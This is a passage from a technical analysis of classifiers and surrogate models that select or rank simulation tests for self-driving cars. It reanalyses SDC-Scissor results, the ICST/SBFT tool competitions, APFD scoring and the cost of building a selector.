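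These speed-ups are hard to reconcile with the classification scores in the same paper. Based on the precision scores for the Frenetic roads, random selection would run about 15% more safe tests than logistic regression and about 5% more than naive Bayes if each method ran the same number of tests. The published speed-ups are much larger, and they are higher for naive Bayes than for logistic regression.

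The single figure for the AsFault roads is also odd, because Birchler and colleagues apply it to all three driving styles. Judging by the precision scores, random selection would run about 30% more safe tests than the selector for the cautious driver, but more than ten times as many for the reckless one. The paper doesn't give a formula for the speed-up or the number of tests each method selected, so readers can't recalculate the figures. The ten-failures experiment is better evidence of the saving because its run counts and times are available.

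### F1 scores up to 96%

The two companion papers on the tool also report high F1 scores in their abstracts. The 2022 paper gives a range of 47% to 90%, although its results table shows scores from 35.1% to 96.4%. In the later paper on the SDC-Scissor software, Birchler and colleagues report scores of up to 96% and also write that the best classifiers scored between 56% and 96%.

The 96% comes from naive Bayes on the AsFault roads with the reckless driver, where 96% of the tests were unsafe. Flagging every test as unsafe would give a higher F1 score of 98%, with 100% recall and 96% precision, but would save no runs. The preprint's headline accuracy of "up to 93.4%" comes from the same classifier and driver, and flagging every test would also be more accurate, at 96%.

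The table compares the best score for each driver with the score from flagging everything, calculated as 2π/(1 + π).

| Roads | Driver | Unsafe share | Best F1 | F1 from flagging every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frenetic | Cautious | 28% | 46.7% | 43.7% |
| Frenetic | Moderate | 34% | 56.1% | 50.8% |
| Frenetic | Reckless | 34% | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| AsFault | Cautious | 26% | 57.9% | 41.9% |
| AsFault | Moderate | 45% | 71.1% | 62.2% |
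| AsFault | Reckless | 96% | 96.4% | 97.8% |

The 56% at the bottom of the published range is the highest score on the Frenetic roads. On those roads, the best classifiers scored 46.7% for the cautious driver and 51.4% for the reckless one. For the reckless driver, naive Bayes found every failure, but only by also flagging about 96% of the safe roads.

The F1 score for the moderate driver on the Frenetic roads may come from a different dataset. The 2022 paper reports the same precision, recall and F1 for that driver, but on 3,559 roads, of which 37% were unsafe, instead of 4,410 roads, of which 34% were unsafe. On the 2022 dataset, flagging every test as unsafe would give an F1 score of 54.5%, less than two points below the best classifier.

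The largest improvement over flagging every test is 16 points, for the cautious driver on the AsFault roads, but the F1 score there is 57.9%, far below the headline figure.

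## Selecting tests while they are being generated

A fixed pool contains a limited number of failures, but a generator keeps producing new roads, so the tester can replace an unsafe road that the selector wrongly rejects. The time needed to find each failure is therefore a more useful measure than the fraction of failures the selector catches.

Suppose it takes g seconds to generate and classify one road. With the symbols used earlier, the average time per failure found is:

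t_u + (f/r) × ((1 − π)/π) × t_s + g/(rπ)

The first two terms cover the failing run and the safe runs, as before. The last term is the time spent generating and classifying roads, including the rejected ones. If f/r stays the same, lower recall adds no safe runs, but it increases the last term because the generator has to make more roads for each failure found.

The table shows the effect when 45% of roads are unsafe, a safe run takes 50 seconds and an unsafe run takes 38.

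| Recall | False-alarm rate | Seconds per failure, g = 3 | Seconds per failure, g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 106 | 144 |
| 80% | 40% | 77 | 124 |
| 40% | 20% | 85 | 180 |
| 40% | 10% | 70 | 164 |

The selector that misses 60% of the failures but rarely raises a false alarm is the best of the three when the generator is fast, but worse than simulating every road when the generator is slow.

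### Six hours with the moderate driver

Birchler and colleagues tested this approach with the moderate BeamNG.AI driver. They gave each of three methods six hours to generate and run random roads. The first method ran every road. The second ran only the roads flagged by a classifier pre-trained on more than 5,600 earlier runs. The six hours don't include the simulation time for those earlier runs. The third started with a classifier trained on just 60 random tests and retrained it on the results of the flagged tests as they came in. The researchers later ran the rejected roads as well to measure recall.

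| | Random generation | Pre-trained | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads run | 472 | 405 | 378 |
| Roads rejected | 0 | 309 | 588 |
| Unsafe tests found | 195 | 265 | 256 |
| Time on unsafe runs | 34% | 52% | over 50% |
| Time on safe runs | 64% | 38% | under 34% |
| Time on generation | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| Time on prediction | – | 4% | 5% |
| Precision | 41% | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| Recall | – | 82% | 59.3% |
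| False-alarm rate | – | 36% | 23% |

Both classifiers ran fewer tests than random generation but found about a third more failures. The average time per failure fell from 111 seconds to 82 with the pre-trained model and 84 with the retrained one.

The retrained model found only nine fewer failures than the pre-trained one, despite its much lower recall. Based on the published rates, it rejected about 176 unsafe roads, while the pre-trained model rejected about 58. The gap in failures was small because the retrained model had a lower false-alarm rate and the generator replaced the roads it rejected.

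Differences in generation time explain the small remaining gap. Based on the time shares, each road took about 0.9 seconds to generate with the random method, 1.8 with the pre-trained model and 2.5 with the retrained one. The reason for these differences is unclear. If they had also taken 0.9 seconds per road, both models would have found roughly 275 failures.

Birchler and colleagues give one set of counts per method and don't say how many times they repeated the experiment. A difference of nine failures could easily be due to chance, but the lead of 60 to 70 over random generation probably isn't.

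The retrained model's 60 starting tests are probably not included in the six hours, since its published precision counts all 378 runs as flagged tests. Running them would take about 45 minutes and reveal about 25 failures, close to what random generation would find in the same time, so including them would barely change the comparison.

### Learning only from flagged tests

In their 2021 preprint, Birchler and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two models. A pre-trained model takes few resources to operate but may miss behaviour that is absent from its training data. A retrained model can fill such gaps, but retraining takes time.

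Retraining corrects the model's mistakes only on roads it flags as unsafe, because the tester runs only those. If the car passes on a flagged road, the next version of the model learns from that result. The tester never runs an unsafe road that the model labels safe, so the model gets no result to learn from.

Suppose the 60 starting tests include three roads with only wide bends, and the car passes all three. Even if the car fails on 30% of such roads, it will pass three in a row about a third of the time. The model may then predict that all roads of this kind are safe and reject every later one, so no new result can correct the error. If the car had failed on all three, the model would have selected more of these roads for testing, and the results would soon have shown that most are safe.

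The retrained model's high precision and low recall fit this pattern but don't prove it happened, because the model also had far less training data, at most about 440 runs. Training another model on 440 randomly chosen runs would show how much of the low recall comes from the small sample and how much from learning only on flagged tests.

A tester who never runs rejected roads wouldn't notice the problem, because they can calculate only precision, out of these rates, from the flagged runs. The retrained model's precision is slightly higher than the pre-trained model's.

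Rejecting a road that would have caused a failure does little harm if the generator can replace it with another of the same kind. But if the model rejects every road of that kind, the tester will keep finding other failures and never find the weakness those roads expose in the driving agent.

### Running some of the rejected roads

The simplest remedy is to run a small random share of the rejected roads and add the results to the training data. In the six-hour experiment, 5% of the retrained model's 588 rejected roads would be about 29 tests, which would take around 22 minutes and produce about nine failures. Running flagged tests for that time would have found about 16, so the random sample would reduce the 256 failures found by around seven.

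Results from rejected roads need extra weight in training. If the tester runs one rejected road in 20, each one it runs should count 20 times, so that the training data has the same mix of roads as the generator's output. Otherwise, flagged roads would still dominate the training data.

Random checks of rejected roads are slow to find a rare kind of road that the model misjudges. If that kind makes up 2% of the rejected roads, 29 checks have only a 44% chance of including one.

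Another remedy is to run the roads that the model is least sure about, such as those with a predicted failure probability between 40% and 60%. Their results are more likely to change the model than another obvious failure. But this remedy doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong, as it could be about the wide bends. A tester could use both remedies, or start from a pre-trained model and retrain it, which would keep the older random runs in the training data. The six-hour experiment didn't include any of these options.

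### Models that stand in for the simulator

SDC-Scissor's classifier filters finished roads, and in this experiment it did not influence which road was generated next. Most of the evidence on simulating uncertain cases comes from a related kind of test generator, which searches for failures. It scores each test, for example by how close the car came to a pedestrian, and builds new tests from those with the worst scores. A surrogate model predicts the score without running the simulation, so it can guide the search as well as save simulation runs.

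In an early driving example, *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. Each simulation took about two minutes. They trained neural networks to predict three scores, including the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, and estimated an error band around each prediction.

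The search simulates a new scenario only if it might be among the worst found so far. For example, suppose scenarios are scored only on how close the car comes to the pedestrian, and the search already has all the scenarios it needs, each with a distance of 1.5 metres or less. If the network predicts 4 metres for a new scenario, give or take 1 metre, even the low end of that range, 3 metres, is too far away, so the search discards the scenario. If it predicts 2 metres with the same margin, the true distance could be 1 metre, so the scenario may be worth simulating.

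Ben Abdessalem and colleagues proved that the search keeps the same scenarios as it would with full simulation, as long as no true score falls outside the band on the side that is worse for the car. With a 95% band, each prediction has a 2.5% chance of breaking this condition. In their experiments, the search found better tests within a limited time when it used the surrogates.

Two years later, the same group took a different approach to testing an automatic braking system. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) simulated every scenario but used a decision tree to choose where to search. They built an early tree from 1,200 scenarios, of which 21% were critical. The tree identified a group in which 69% were critical, where the road was curved and the pedestrian moved at 7.2 km/h or more within a certain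 range of directions. The search then generated new scenarios inside such groups, and the researchers rebuilt the tree from all the results. The search with trees found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than the same search without them.

The method concentrates on groups where between 50% and 95% of the scenarios are critical, because the tree is less certain there. But it runs no further tests in groups below 50%, so it can miss critical scenarios in them, much as a selector retrained only on flagged roads can miss failures on roads it doesn't flag.

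### Recent results

*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) comes closest to SDC-Scissor's set-up, with a random generator and a learned filter. The filter is a neural network that predicts how close a drone will fly to two box-shaped obstacles. It was trained and validated on 2,716 simulated layouts. The tool generates batches of new layouts, keeps a short list of those with the smallest predicted clearance, swaps in others to make the list more varied, and simulates only the final list.

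On average, 42% of the simulated tests brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with about 10% for the random generator that supplied the training data. That is about 2.4 runs per critical test instead of ten. The filter can be this strict, even if it discards many critical layouts, because generating new ones takes almost no computation. The network's predictions were less reliable on missions with different flight paths.

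Shrinah and colleagues describe ARIsTEO, an earlier tool that also refines its surrogate during the search, when a predicted failure turns out not to be a failure in the original model. Like retraining on flagged roads, this corrects false alarms but not missed failures.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what a surrogate can miss. One of the methods it compares uses a surrogate's prediction only when the whole error band lies on one side of the pass/fail threshold, and simulates the scenario otherwise. The paper also groups all the failures by measurements such as speed and closest distance, then counts how many of these groups each method found.

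The paper's own method, SimFusion, uses a second, faster simulator instead of a surrogate. A classifier predicts whether the fast and slow simulators would agree on the result. If the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, the scenario runs in the fast simulator. The table gives averages over six searches and counts a failure only if it also occurs in the slow simulator.

| Scenario | Failures: slow simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion | Kinds of failure: slow simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
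|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 76 | 164 | 247 | 60% | 11% | 94% |
| Car cutting in | 129 | 88 | 177 | 83% | 17% | 100% |
| Highway lane change | 16 | 37 | 44 | 77% | 55% | 88% |

In the pedestrian scenario, the surrogate found more than twice as many failures as full simulation, but only 11% of the kinds of failure, compared with 60%. A tester who counted only failures would therefore have chosen the surrogate. When another car cut in, the surrogate found fewer failures and fewer kinds, and its six searches each found between 15 and 125 failures.

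Simulating the uncertain cases wasn't enough here, possibly because the width of the error band came from the surrogate's average error on a validation set. A scenario unlike anything in the training data would get the same band as a familiar one, so the surrogate's prediction could be wrong without being flagged as uncertain.

SimFusion did better on both measures, but its classifier may account for less of the improvement than Sorokin and colleagues suggest. They also tried choosing between the two simulators at random, and SimFusion beat that version by 17% on the pedestrian and cutting-in scenarios and by 22% on the lane change. If those percentages refer to the number of failures, most of the gain would come from adding a fast simulator, since random choice would have found about 36 failures in the lane change, more than twice as many as the slow simulator.

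SimFusion also misses failures. Sorokin and colleagues sampled scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the slow one. The car failed in 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the lane-change scenarios.

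## Turning predictions into a test run: cut-offs, rankings and competition results

A classifier usually gives each road a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the car will fail. The tester can then simulate every road that scores above a chosen cut-off, or rank all the roads from highest score to lowest and simulate them in that order until time runs out.

A cut-off suits a generator that keeps producing roads, because the selector can accept or reject each road as it arrives. But the number of runs then depends on the roads, so a cut-off of 0.5 might flag 30 roads in one pool of 100 and 70 in another. A ranking needs the complete pool at the start, but it fits any budget. With an hour available and 30 seconds per run, the tester runs the top 120 roads, and a second hour would cover the next 120.

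A ranking also works with less accurate scores because it uses only their order, whereas a cut-off depends on their values. For example, a tester who will accept at most five runs for each extra failure should test only roads with at least a 20% chance of failing, so the cut-off is 0.2. This works only if about 20% of the roads that score 0.2 fail.

Oversampling the failures in the training data makes a classifier's scores higher than the real chance of failure. With the Driver.AI data, where 19% of the tests failed, an otherwise accurate classifier would give a score of 0.5 to a road whose real chance of failure is about 19%. The tester would have to correct the scores before choosing a cut-off, but the correction wouldn't change the order of the roads.

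### Ten scored tests

This invented pool has ten roads, four of them unsafe, in order of their scores.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Result if run | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |

Lowering the cut-off finds more failures but also adds safe runs.

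| Cut-off | Runs | Failures found | Failures missed | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.7 finds two more failures and adds one safe run. Lowering it further to 0.5 adds two more safe runs but no failures. The tester can't know this in advance, because the results in the first table are only available after the roads have been tested. Testers usually choose a cut-off by trying several on labelled runs that the classifier hasn't trained on and that have about the same proportion of unsafe roads as the new pool.

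### The 2025 selection competition

Five tools entered the 2025 competition at ICST, a conference on software testing. Birchler and colleagues treated each of the 36 SensoDat collections as a separate test suite. Each tool received 80% of a collection, with results, to prepare on, then chose tests from the remaining 20% without seeing their results. All the tests had already run, so the organisers only had to look up the results of the chosen tests.

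They measured the fault-to-selection ratio (precision), the simulation time per failure found, the number of tests selected, the diversity of the roads and the time each tool took. They didn't report recall, but the random baseline allows a rough estimate. It selected each test with a probability of one half and averaged 88 selections, so an average suite had about 176 tests. About 38% of the tests it selected failed, which implies about 67 failures per suite.

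The table gives averages over the 36 suites. The last two columns are estimates, with recall rounded to the nearest 5%. They are products of averages, so they could be several points off.

| Tool | Tests chosen | Fault-to-selection ratio | Simulation time per failure | Failures found (approx.) | Recall (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 0.80 | 65 s | 55 | 80% |
| DRVN | 14 | 0.74 | 73 s | 10 | 15% |
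| Graph Selector | 72 | 0.54 | 116 s | 39 | 60% |
| CertiFail | 48 | 0.52 | 129 s | 25 | 35% |
| DETOUR | 68 | 0.47 | 124 s | 32 | 50% |
| Random | 88 | 0.38 | 156 s | 33 | 50% |

ITS4SDC, the tool that reads a road's bends in order, did best on both published ratios. It cut the simulation time per failure by 58%. It also avoided about 85% of the safe runs that random selection would have needed to find the same number of failures, as calculated from its precision and the share of unsafe tests. Logistic regression avoided about 60% of such runs in the SDC-Scissor pool experiments. ITS4SDC was also consistent, with a precision of at least 69% in every suite.

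DRVN, which classifies pictures of roads, had nearly the same precision but found only about a fifth as many failures. Its higher cut-off explains part of the gap, but more of it is probably due to the variety step that Bartlett and colleagues added, which deliberately discards many probable failures.

That would be a reasonable trade if the discarded roads exposed the same weaknesses as the ones it kept. The competition results don't show whether they did. According to the published description, the diversity measure is the average curvature of the chosen roads, so it reflects how sharply the roads bend rather than how much they differ from each other. Ten copies of one hairpin road would score the same as that road alone. All the tools, including random selection, had similar diversity scores.

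CertiFail had higher precision than DETOUR but needed slightly more simulation time per failure. Multiplying precision by simulation time per failure shows that the chosen tests lasted about 67 seconds for CertiFail and 58 for DETOUR. Choosing long roads can therefore offset some of the benefit of higher precision.

SBFT, a workshop on search-based and fuzz testing, held a parallel competition that year. Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025) report in *SBFT Tool Competition 2025* that its only entrant was RoadGeom, the transformer-based selector with a precision of 19%.

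### Scoring a ranking

In 2026 the organisers changed the task from selection to prioritisation. Precision and recall depend on where the tester stops, so a ranking needs a different measure. The standard one is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For a suite of n tests with m failures:

APFD = 1 − (sum of the failures' positions)/(n × m) + 1/(2n)

In the invented pool, the failures are in positions 1, 2, 4 and 7, which add up to 14. The APFD is 1 − 14/40 + 1/20, or 0.70. A higher value means the failures come earlier, and random orders average 0.50. APFD is the area under the line on a graph of the share of failures found against the share of tests run.

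Even a perfect ranking can't reach 1, because the failures can't all come first. The best it can do is put them in positions 1 to m, which add up to m(m + 1)/2. Substituting this into the formula gives:

best APFD = 1 − m/(2n) = 1 − π/2

The best possible APFD for the ten roads is 0.80, and the worst is 0.20. In a pool where 5% of the roads are unsafe, the best would be 0.975, so a score of 0.80 would be well short of perfect.

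A more comparable figure is the share of pairs in the right order. Take every possible pair of one unsafe test and one safe test, and count how often the unsafe one comes first. This share follows from the APFD:

pairs in the right order = 1 − (1 − π/2 − APFD)/(1 − π)

The ten roads form 24 such pairs. The ranking gets 20 of them right, or 83%, and the formula gives the same result.

### The 2026 ranking competitions

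Under ICST's joint call for entries, teams could enter at either ICST or SBFT, and the organisers ranked the tools at each venue separately. ICST received four tools, and SBFT received one, ITEP4SDC.

Aryan and colleagues drew suites of 10 to 200 tests at random from the whole SensoDat dataset. The organisers no longer used the dataset's collections as suites, because that would have made the competition predictable. Each tool received one suite to prepare on and then ranked the others.

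RoadFury and RTE4SDC use transformers. EagleSemble averages the failure probabilities from three transformers (Aquilino, Ritacco and Riccio, 2026, *EagleSemble at the ICST 2026 Tool Competition*). KSERESNET uses a convolutional network, which detects local patterns along the road. The third column below applies the formula for pairs, using SensoDat's unsafe share of 39%.

| Tool | APFD | Pairs in the right order (approx.) | Simulation time to first failure | Suites ranked successfully |
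|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadFury | 0.80 | 99% | 52 s | 100% |
| ITEP4SDC | 0.79 | 97% | 55 s | 14.3% |
| EagleSemble | 0.78 | 96% | 46 s | 14.5% |
| RTE4SDC | 0.77 | 94% | 48 s | 100% |
| KSERESNET | 0.62 | 70% | 78 s | 100% |
| Random | 0.50 | 50% | 146 s | 100% |

The figures for ITEP4SDC and random order are identical in the two competition reports, so the ICST organisers probably reused the SBFT results.

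The four best tools took about as long to find a failure as one test takes to run, so the road they ranked first usually failed. Their times ranged from 46 to 55 seconds, and the differences are probably due more to the length of that road than to the quality of the ranking.

Finding the last failure takes much longer. RoadFury reached it after 3,273 seconds on average, compared with 5,781 for random order. Even with the best tool, a tester who wants every failure would therefore have to run more than half of the suite, and wouldn't know when to stop.

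ITEP4SDC and EagleSemble failed to produce a valid ranking for about 86% of the suites, and their scores cover only the suites they ranked. If the tester ran the other suites in random order, each tool's average score would be about 0.54.

Aryan and colleagues call for further investigation of the failures at SBFT. The similar failure rates suggest a shared cause. Both tools divide roads into segments between consecutive points, and Güllü and colleagues note that networks like theirs need an input of fixed size. If 3% of SensoDat's roads had an unexpected number of points, and one such road were enough to stop a tool from ranking its suite, the tools would succeed about 14% of the time, averaged over suites of 10 to 200 tests.

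If this is right, most of the successes came from small suites. About 74% of ten-test suites would contain no problem road, compared with 0.2% of 200-test suites. EagleSemble's results fit this pattern. It reached the last failure in 2,053 seconds, sooner than RoadFury, although its APFD was lower. A simple remedy would be for a tool to give an unreadable road a middling score and rank the rest as usual.

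### Did the tools train on the test roads?

With an unsafe share of 39%, the best possible average APFD is about 0.81, and RoadFury scored 0.80. This is surprising because the suites mixed tests from collections with different driving settings. Prakash, Birchler and colleagues report in *SBFT/ICST Tool Competition* that a tool ranking a suite receives only an identifier and the points of each road. The tool isn't told whether the driver was cautious or reckless, so even one that judged each road's difficulty perfectly should make some mistakes.

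One possible explanation is that some tools had already trained on the roads they ranked. The organisers kept the suites secret, but they drew them from a public dataset. The tools' own papers show how much overlap was possible:

- Bartlett and colleagues trained DRVN on SensoDat for the 2025 competition. Their paper doesn't mention excluding any roads that the organisers might use.
- Gullu and colleagues also trained ITEP4SDC on SensoDat and mention no exclusions.
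- Aquilino and colleagues trained EagleSemble on 90% of SensoDat. The organisers drew from the whole dataset, so about nine in ten roads in a typical suite would have been in EagleSemble's training data.

EagleSemble's own evaluation may have the same problem. Aquilino and colleagues report an APFD of 0.794 on a random set of 6,675 tests, but the 10% of SensoDat they held back contains only about 3,258 tests. If all 6,675 came from SensoDat, at least half had been in the training data.

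The ICST competition report describes RTE4SDC as pre-trained but doesn't identify the training data for RTE4SDC, RoadFury or KSERESNET. One suite of at most 200 tests is very little data for training a transformer, so RoadFury was probably pre-trained too. SensoDat would be an obvious source of training data.

ITS4SDC may be an exception. Güllü and colleagues don't name the training data in their competition paper, but in their longer paper they train the model on 10,000 roads they generated themselves. If they entered that model, its 2025 result is the best evidence from either year that a selector can work on roads from a different source than its training roads.

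In the competition, ITS4SDC had a recall of roughly 80% and a false-alarm rate of roughly 12%. Its rates were almost the same in cross-validation on its own roads, but much worse on the older set of 3,559 tests, where recall was 54% and the false-alarm rate was 33%. These results could mean either that the older set is unusual or that the competition version had different training data.

Some of the high scores in 2026 could also be genuine. If a tester runs all the flagged tests first, in random order, and then the rest, the expected APFD is:

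1/2 + (1 − π)(r − f)/2

With ITS4SDC's estimated rates from 2025, this gives an APFD of about 0.71. The random forest that Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues trained on SensoDat road features had a recall of 87% and a false-alarm rate of about 9% on tests outside its training data, which gives about 0.74. Sorting the tests by score within each group should raise both figures. An APFD in the high 0.70s therefore seems possible without any overlap, but RoadFury's almost perfect order is harder to explain that way.

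Even tests outside the training data may not be a strict check, because some may closely resemble training roads. Organizers could make the competition stricter by generating and simulating new roads after the tools' final submission. Until someone does this, a tester should expect a score below 0.80 on a new pool with the same unsafe share.

### Counting simulation time

APFD treats a ten-second test and a two-minute test as equally expensive. Its cost-aware version, APFDc, replaces positions with simulation time. Let T be the time needed to run the whole suite, c the total time that has passed when a failing test ends, and t the length of that test. The standard formula, which Birchler and colleagues used in their 2021 prioritisation study, counts each failure as found halfway through its test:

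APFDc = 1 − (sum of (c − t/2))/(m × T)

Both 2026 competition reports print a different formula:

APFDc = 1 − (sum of c)/(m × T) + 1/(2m)

When all the tests take the same time, APFDc should equal APFD. For the ten invented roads, the standard APFDc formula gives 0.70, which matches APFD, but the printed one gives 0.775. The printed formula can also give scores above 1. If a suite has ten tests of equal duration and only the first fails, the score is 1 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.4.

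The organisers seem to have calculated scores with the printed formula, because random order should average 0.50 but scored 0.52 in the competition. The extra term would add between 0.01 and 0.02 on average for suites of these sizes. It adds almost nothing in a very large suite, and Aquilino and colleagues report 0.5005 for random order on their 6,675 tests.

The error is small, but it favours tools that succeed mainly on small suites, where 1/(2m) is larger. RoadFury, EagleSemble and ITEP4SDC all had an APFDc of 0.83, although RoadFury had the highest APFD. If the other two tools ranked mostly small suites, the extra term may partly explain the tie.

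When tests differ in length, their ranking should account for running time as well as the probability of failure. Suppose one road has a 90% chance of failure and takes 60 seconds, and another has a 60% chance and takes 20 seconds. The first yields 1.5 failures per 100 seconds on average and the second yields 3, so the second should run first. Gullu and colleagues plan something similar for ITEP4SDC. When roads have similar failure probabilities, the tool would also consider their length and how far the car is likely to get before it fails.

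### Ranking without past results

The 2021 study introduced SDC-Prioritizer, which ranks tests without any labelled runs. It measures how different two roads are using SDC-Scissor's sixteen road features, combined into ten to remove overlap. A genetic algorithm then starts with 100 possible orders and improves them over 4,000 rounds to find one that puts varied, quick tests early. The better of its two versions treats variety and running time as separate goals and picks a compromise between them.

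With the cautious BeamNG.AI driver, this version found 234 of the 312 failures in the first fifth of the simulation time, while the best random order found 87. With Driver.AI, it found 845 of 1,045, while the best random order found 225. Its average APFDc was about 0.82, three points above a simpler method that repeatedly picks the test with the most variety per unit of simulation time.

The Driver.AI result is remarkable because SDC-Scissor's trained classifiers could barely predict that driver's failures. Variety alone is unlikely to explain it. Putting quick tests first fits more tests into the first fifth of the time, and failing tests tend to be shorter. If the tool's duration figures came from recorded run times instead of road length, they would already contain information about the results. Birchler and colleagues didn't compare SDC-Prioritizer with an order based only on duration,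 a comparison that would have shown how much the variety added.

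## Counting what the selector itself costs

The savings in the ten-failures experiment don't account for building the selector. That takes simulation time, computing time and a person's work, and keeping the selector current takes more of each. The table lists these requirements for SDC-Scissor, using figures that Birchler and colleagues report or that follow from their results.

| Cost | When it arises | Size for SDC-Scissor |
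|---|---|---|
| Labelled runs | Before training | 4,068 runs, about 50 hours of simulation |
| Feature design | Once | About a week of one person's work |
| Feature extraction | For every road | 158 seconds for all the tests |
| Model training | At each training | 0.139 seconds on 60 runs, 0.685 seconds on 5,643 |
| Prediction | For every new road | About 1.2 seconds |
| Upkeep | When the record goes out of date | 3,559 new runs, about 12 hours, after one simulator update |

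The 50 hours is an estimate based on 2,034 safe training runs at 50 seconds each and 2,034 unsafe ones at 38 seconds each, the run times in the ten-failures experiment. The prediction time comes from the six-hour experiment, where the pre-trained model spent 4% of the time making predictions for 714 roads. Extracting the features takes a few hundredths of a second per road, so a faster implementation could probably remove most of the prediction time.

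Birchler and colleagues leave the training of the logistic model out of their comparisons because it uses almost no resources. They also leave out the preparation of the training data, which they call "a very high cost to be sustained upfront" that is worthwhile only over a long period of testing. Their account of this preparation covers the week of work and the 158 seconds, but not the simulation time for the labelled runs, which is over a thousand times longer than the feature extraction.

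### The break-even condition

Software engineers worked out the general form of this problem long before anyone applied machine learning to it. Leung and White (1991), in *A cost model to compare regression test strategies*, compared rerunning every old test with running a selection. Kim, Porter and Rothermel, in *An Empirical Study of Regression Test Application Frequency*, give the model's condition for selection to be worthwhile:

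s × |T′| < r × (|T| − |T′|)

Here |T| is the number of tests in the pool, |T′| is the number selected, s is the average cost of selection per selected test, and r is the average cost of running a test and checking its result. In the invented pool of 100 roads, the selector chose 40 and skipped 60. At 50 seconds per run, skipping 60 saves 3,000 seconds, so selection is worthwhile if it takes less than 75 seconds per selected test. SDC-Scissor is well below that limit, since classifying 100 roads at 1.2 seconds each takes 120 seconds, or 3 seconds per selected test.

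The inequality covers only direct costs. Leung and White's model also has indirect costs, such as tool development and database maintenance, and the labelled runs fit best among these because the tester needs them before selecting anything. Including them gives a condition for the selector's whole useful life:

n × (S − P) > B + k × R

The tester runs n searches for failures. In each search, the selector saves time S in simulation and uses time P for prediction. Building the selector takes time B, and each of its k renewals takes time R.

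Kim and colleagues point out that Leung and White's model leaves out the cost of faults that the selected tests fail to detect. *What helped, and what did not?* (2021), a comparison of ways to make software testing cheaper, describes a rule from 2015 that includes it. The rule skips a test only when running it would cost more, on average, than leaving it out, counting both machine time and people's time. Suppose a run takes 50 seconds and a missed failure wastes the equivalent of an hour. The tester should then run any road with more than a 1.4% chance of failure, which leaves few roads to skip. Selection makes more sense when the tester can't run everything, or when a miss does little harm because another test will soon expose the same fault.

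### Payback in the ten-failures experiment

Each search in that experiment ended at the tenth failure, with or without the selector, so the time the selector saved is easy to compare with the 50 hours of training runs. The table leaves out other overhead for now.

| Unsafe share | Time saved per search | Searches to pay back | Testing time without the selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,422 s | 53 | 124 hours |
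| 30% | 775 s | 230 | 105 hours |
| 50% | 227 s | 790 | 183 hours |
| 70% | 147 s | 1,200 | 197 hours |

The last column shows how long the same searches would take with random selection. The pools differ much less in this time than in the number of searches. A search in the 70% pool takes under ten minutes even without a selector, so 1,200 of them take only about eight days of simulation. A team that always has simulations running would make up the time spent on the selector in four to nine days of testing. A team that runs one search a day would need less than two months in the 5% pool and more than three years in the 70% pool. If that team had to replace its labelled runs every six months, it would make up the time before each replacement only in the 5% pool.

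Prediction adds little to this. To flag the 98.5 tests it ran in the 5% pool, the selector had to classify about 280 roads, which would take around 340 seconds. Including that time would raise the number of searches needed to break even from 53 to 58.

The result also depends little on which of the paper's run times is right. If tests took 12.4 seconds, as in the newer dataset, the training runs would take 14 hours, but each search would save proportionately less time. Counting runs instead of seconds gives 56 searches for the 5% pool.

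However, using the selector on a fixed pool of this size could never save enough time to make up for the training runs. That would require finding 530 failures, and the 5% pool had only 55 unsafe tests. Running all 1,116 tests in the pool would take about 15 hours, less than a third of the time needed for the training runs. A selector therefore saves time overall only with a steady supply of new tests, or many pools like the one it was built for.

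The week of feature design could cost more than the simulation time. Suppose, for illustration, that a simulation machine costs $1 an hour and an engineer $60. The training runs then cost $50 and the week of work $2,400. A search in the 5% pool saves about 95 cents, so it would take about 2,600 searches to recover both costs. Shorter searches may also save the engineer some waiting, which this estimate leaves out. Still, a team with cheap computers has little reason to design its own features if it can use SDC-Scissor's public ones.

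Connecting a tool to a company's own equipment takes work too. Birchler and colleagues spent about five months integrating SDC-Scissor at AICAS, a company whose software runs in more than five million cars. That figure is too high for selection alone, because it includes the paper's experiments and the hardest part of the integration, which was converting simulated drives into messages for a car's internal network.

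### Labelled runs as a by-product

Counting all 50 hours against the selector often overstates its overhead. A team that already simulates new roads every night gets labelled runs anyway, and only has to store each road with its settings and result. Beyond that, the selector requires only the feature work, about a second of training, and the predictions.

The 4,068 training runs also found 2,034 failures, and a tester who wanted to study those failures would have had to run the tests anyway. The training runs should count fully against the selector only when a team does them purely to train the model, for instance to relabel old roads whose failures the team already understands.

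Reusing ordinary test runs as training data helps less when failures are rare, although that is when a selector saves the most time per search. If 5% of roads were unsafe, 4,068 ordinary runs would contain only about 200 failures. Collecting 2,034 failures would take about 40,700 runs, or 560 hours, and the selector would need about 590 searches instead of 53 to save as much time as it took to prepare. The experiment didn't need these extra runs because it drew its training set and its pool of 5% unsafe tests from a collection in which 45% of the tests were unsafe.

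### Starting with 60 runs

A selector may not need thousands of labelled runs to be useful. In the six-hour experiment, the retrained model started with 60 runs and found almost as many failures as the model pre-trained on over 5,600. The table below shows how much longer random generation would have needed to find the same number of failures.

| | Pre-trained | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
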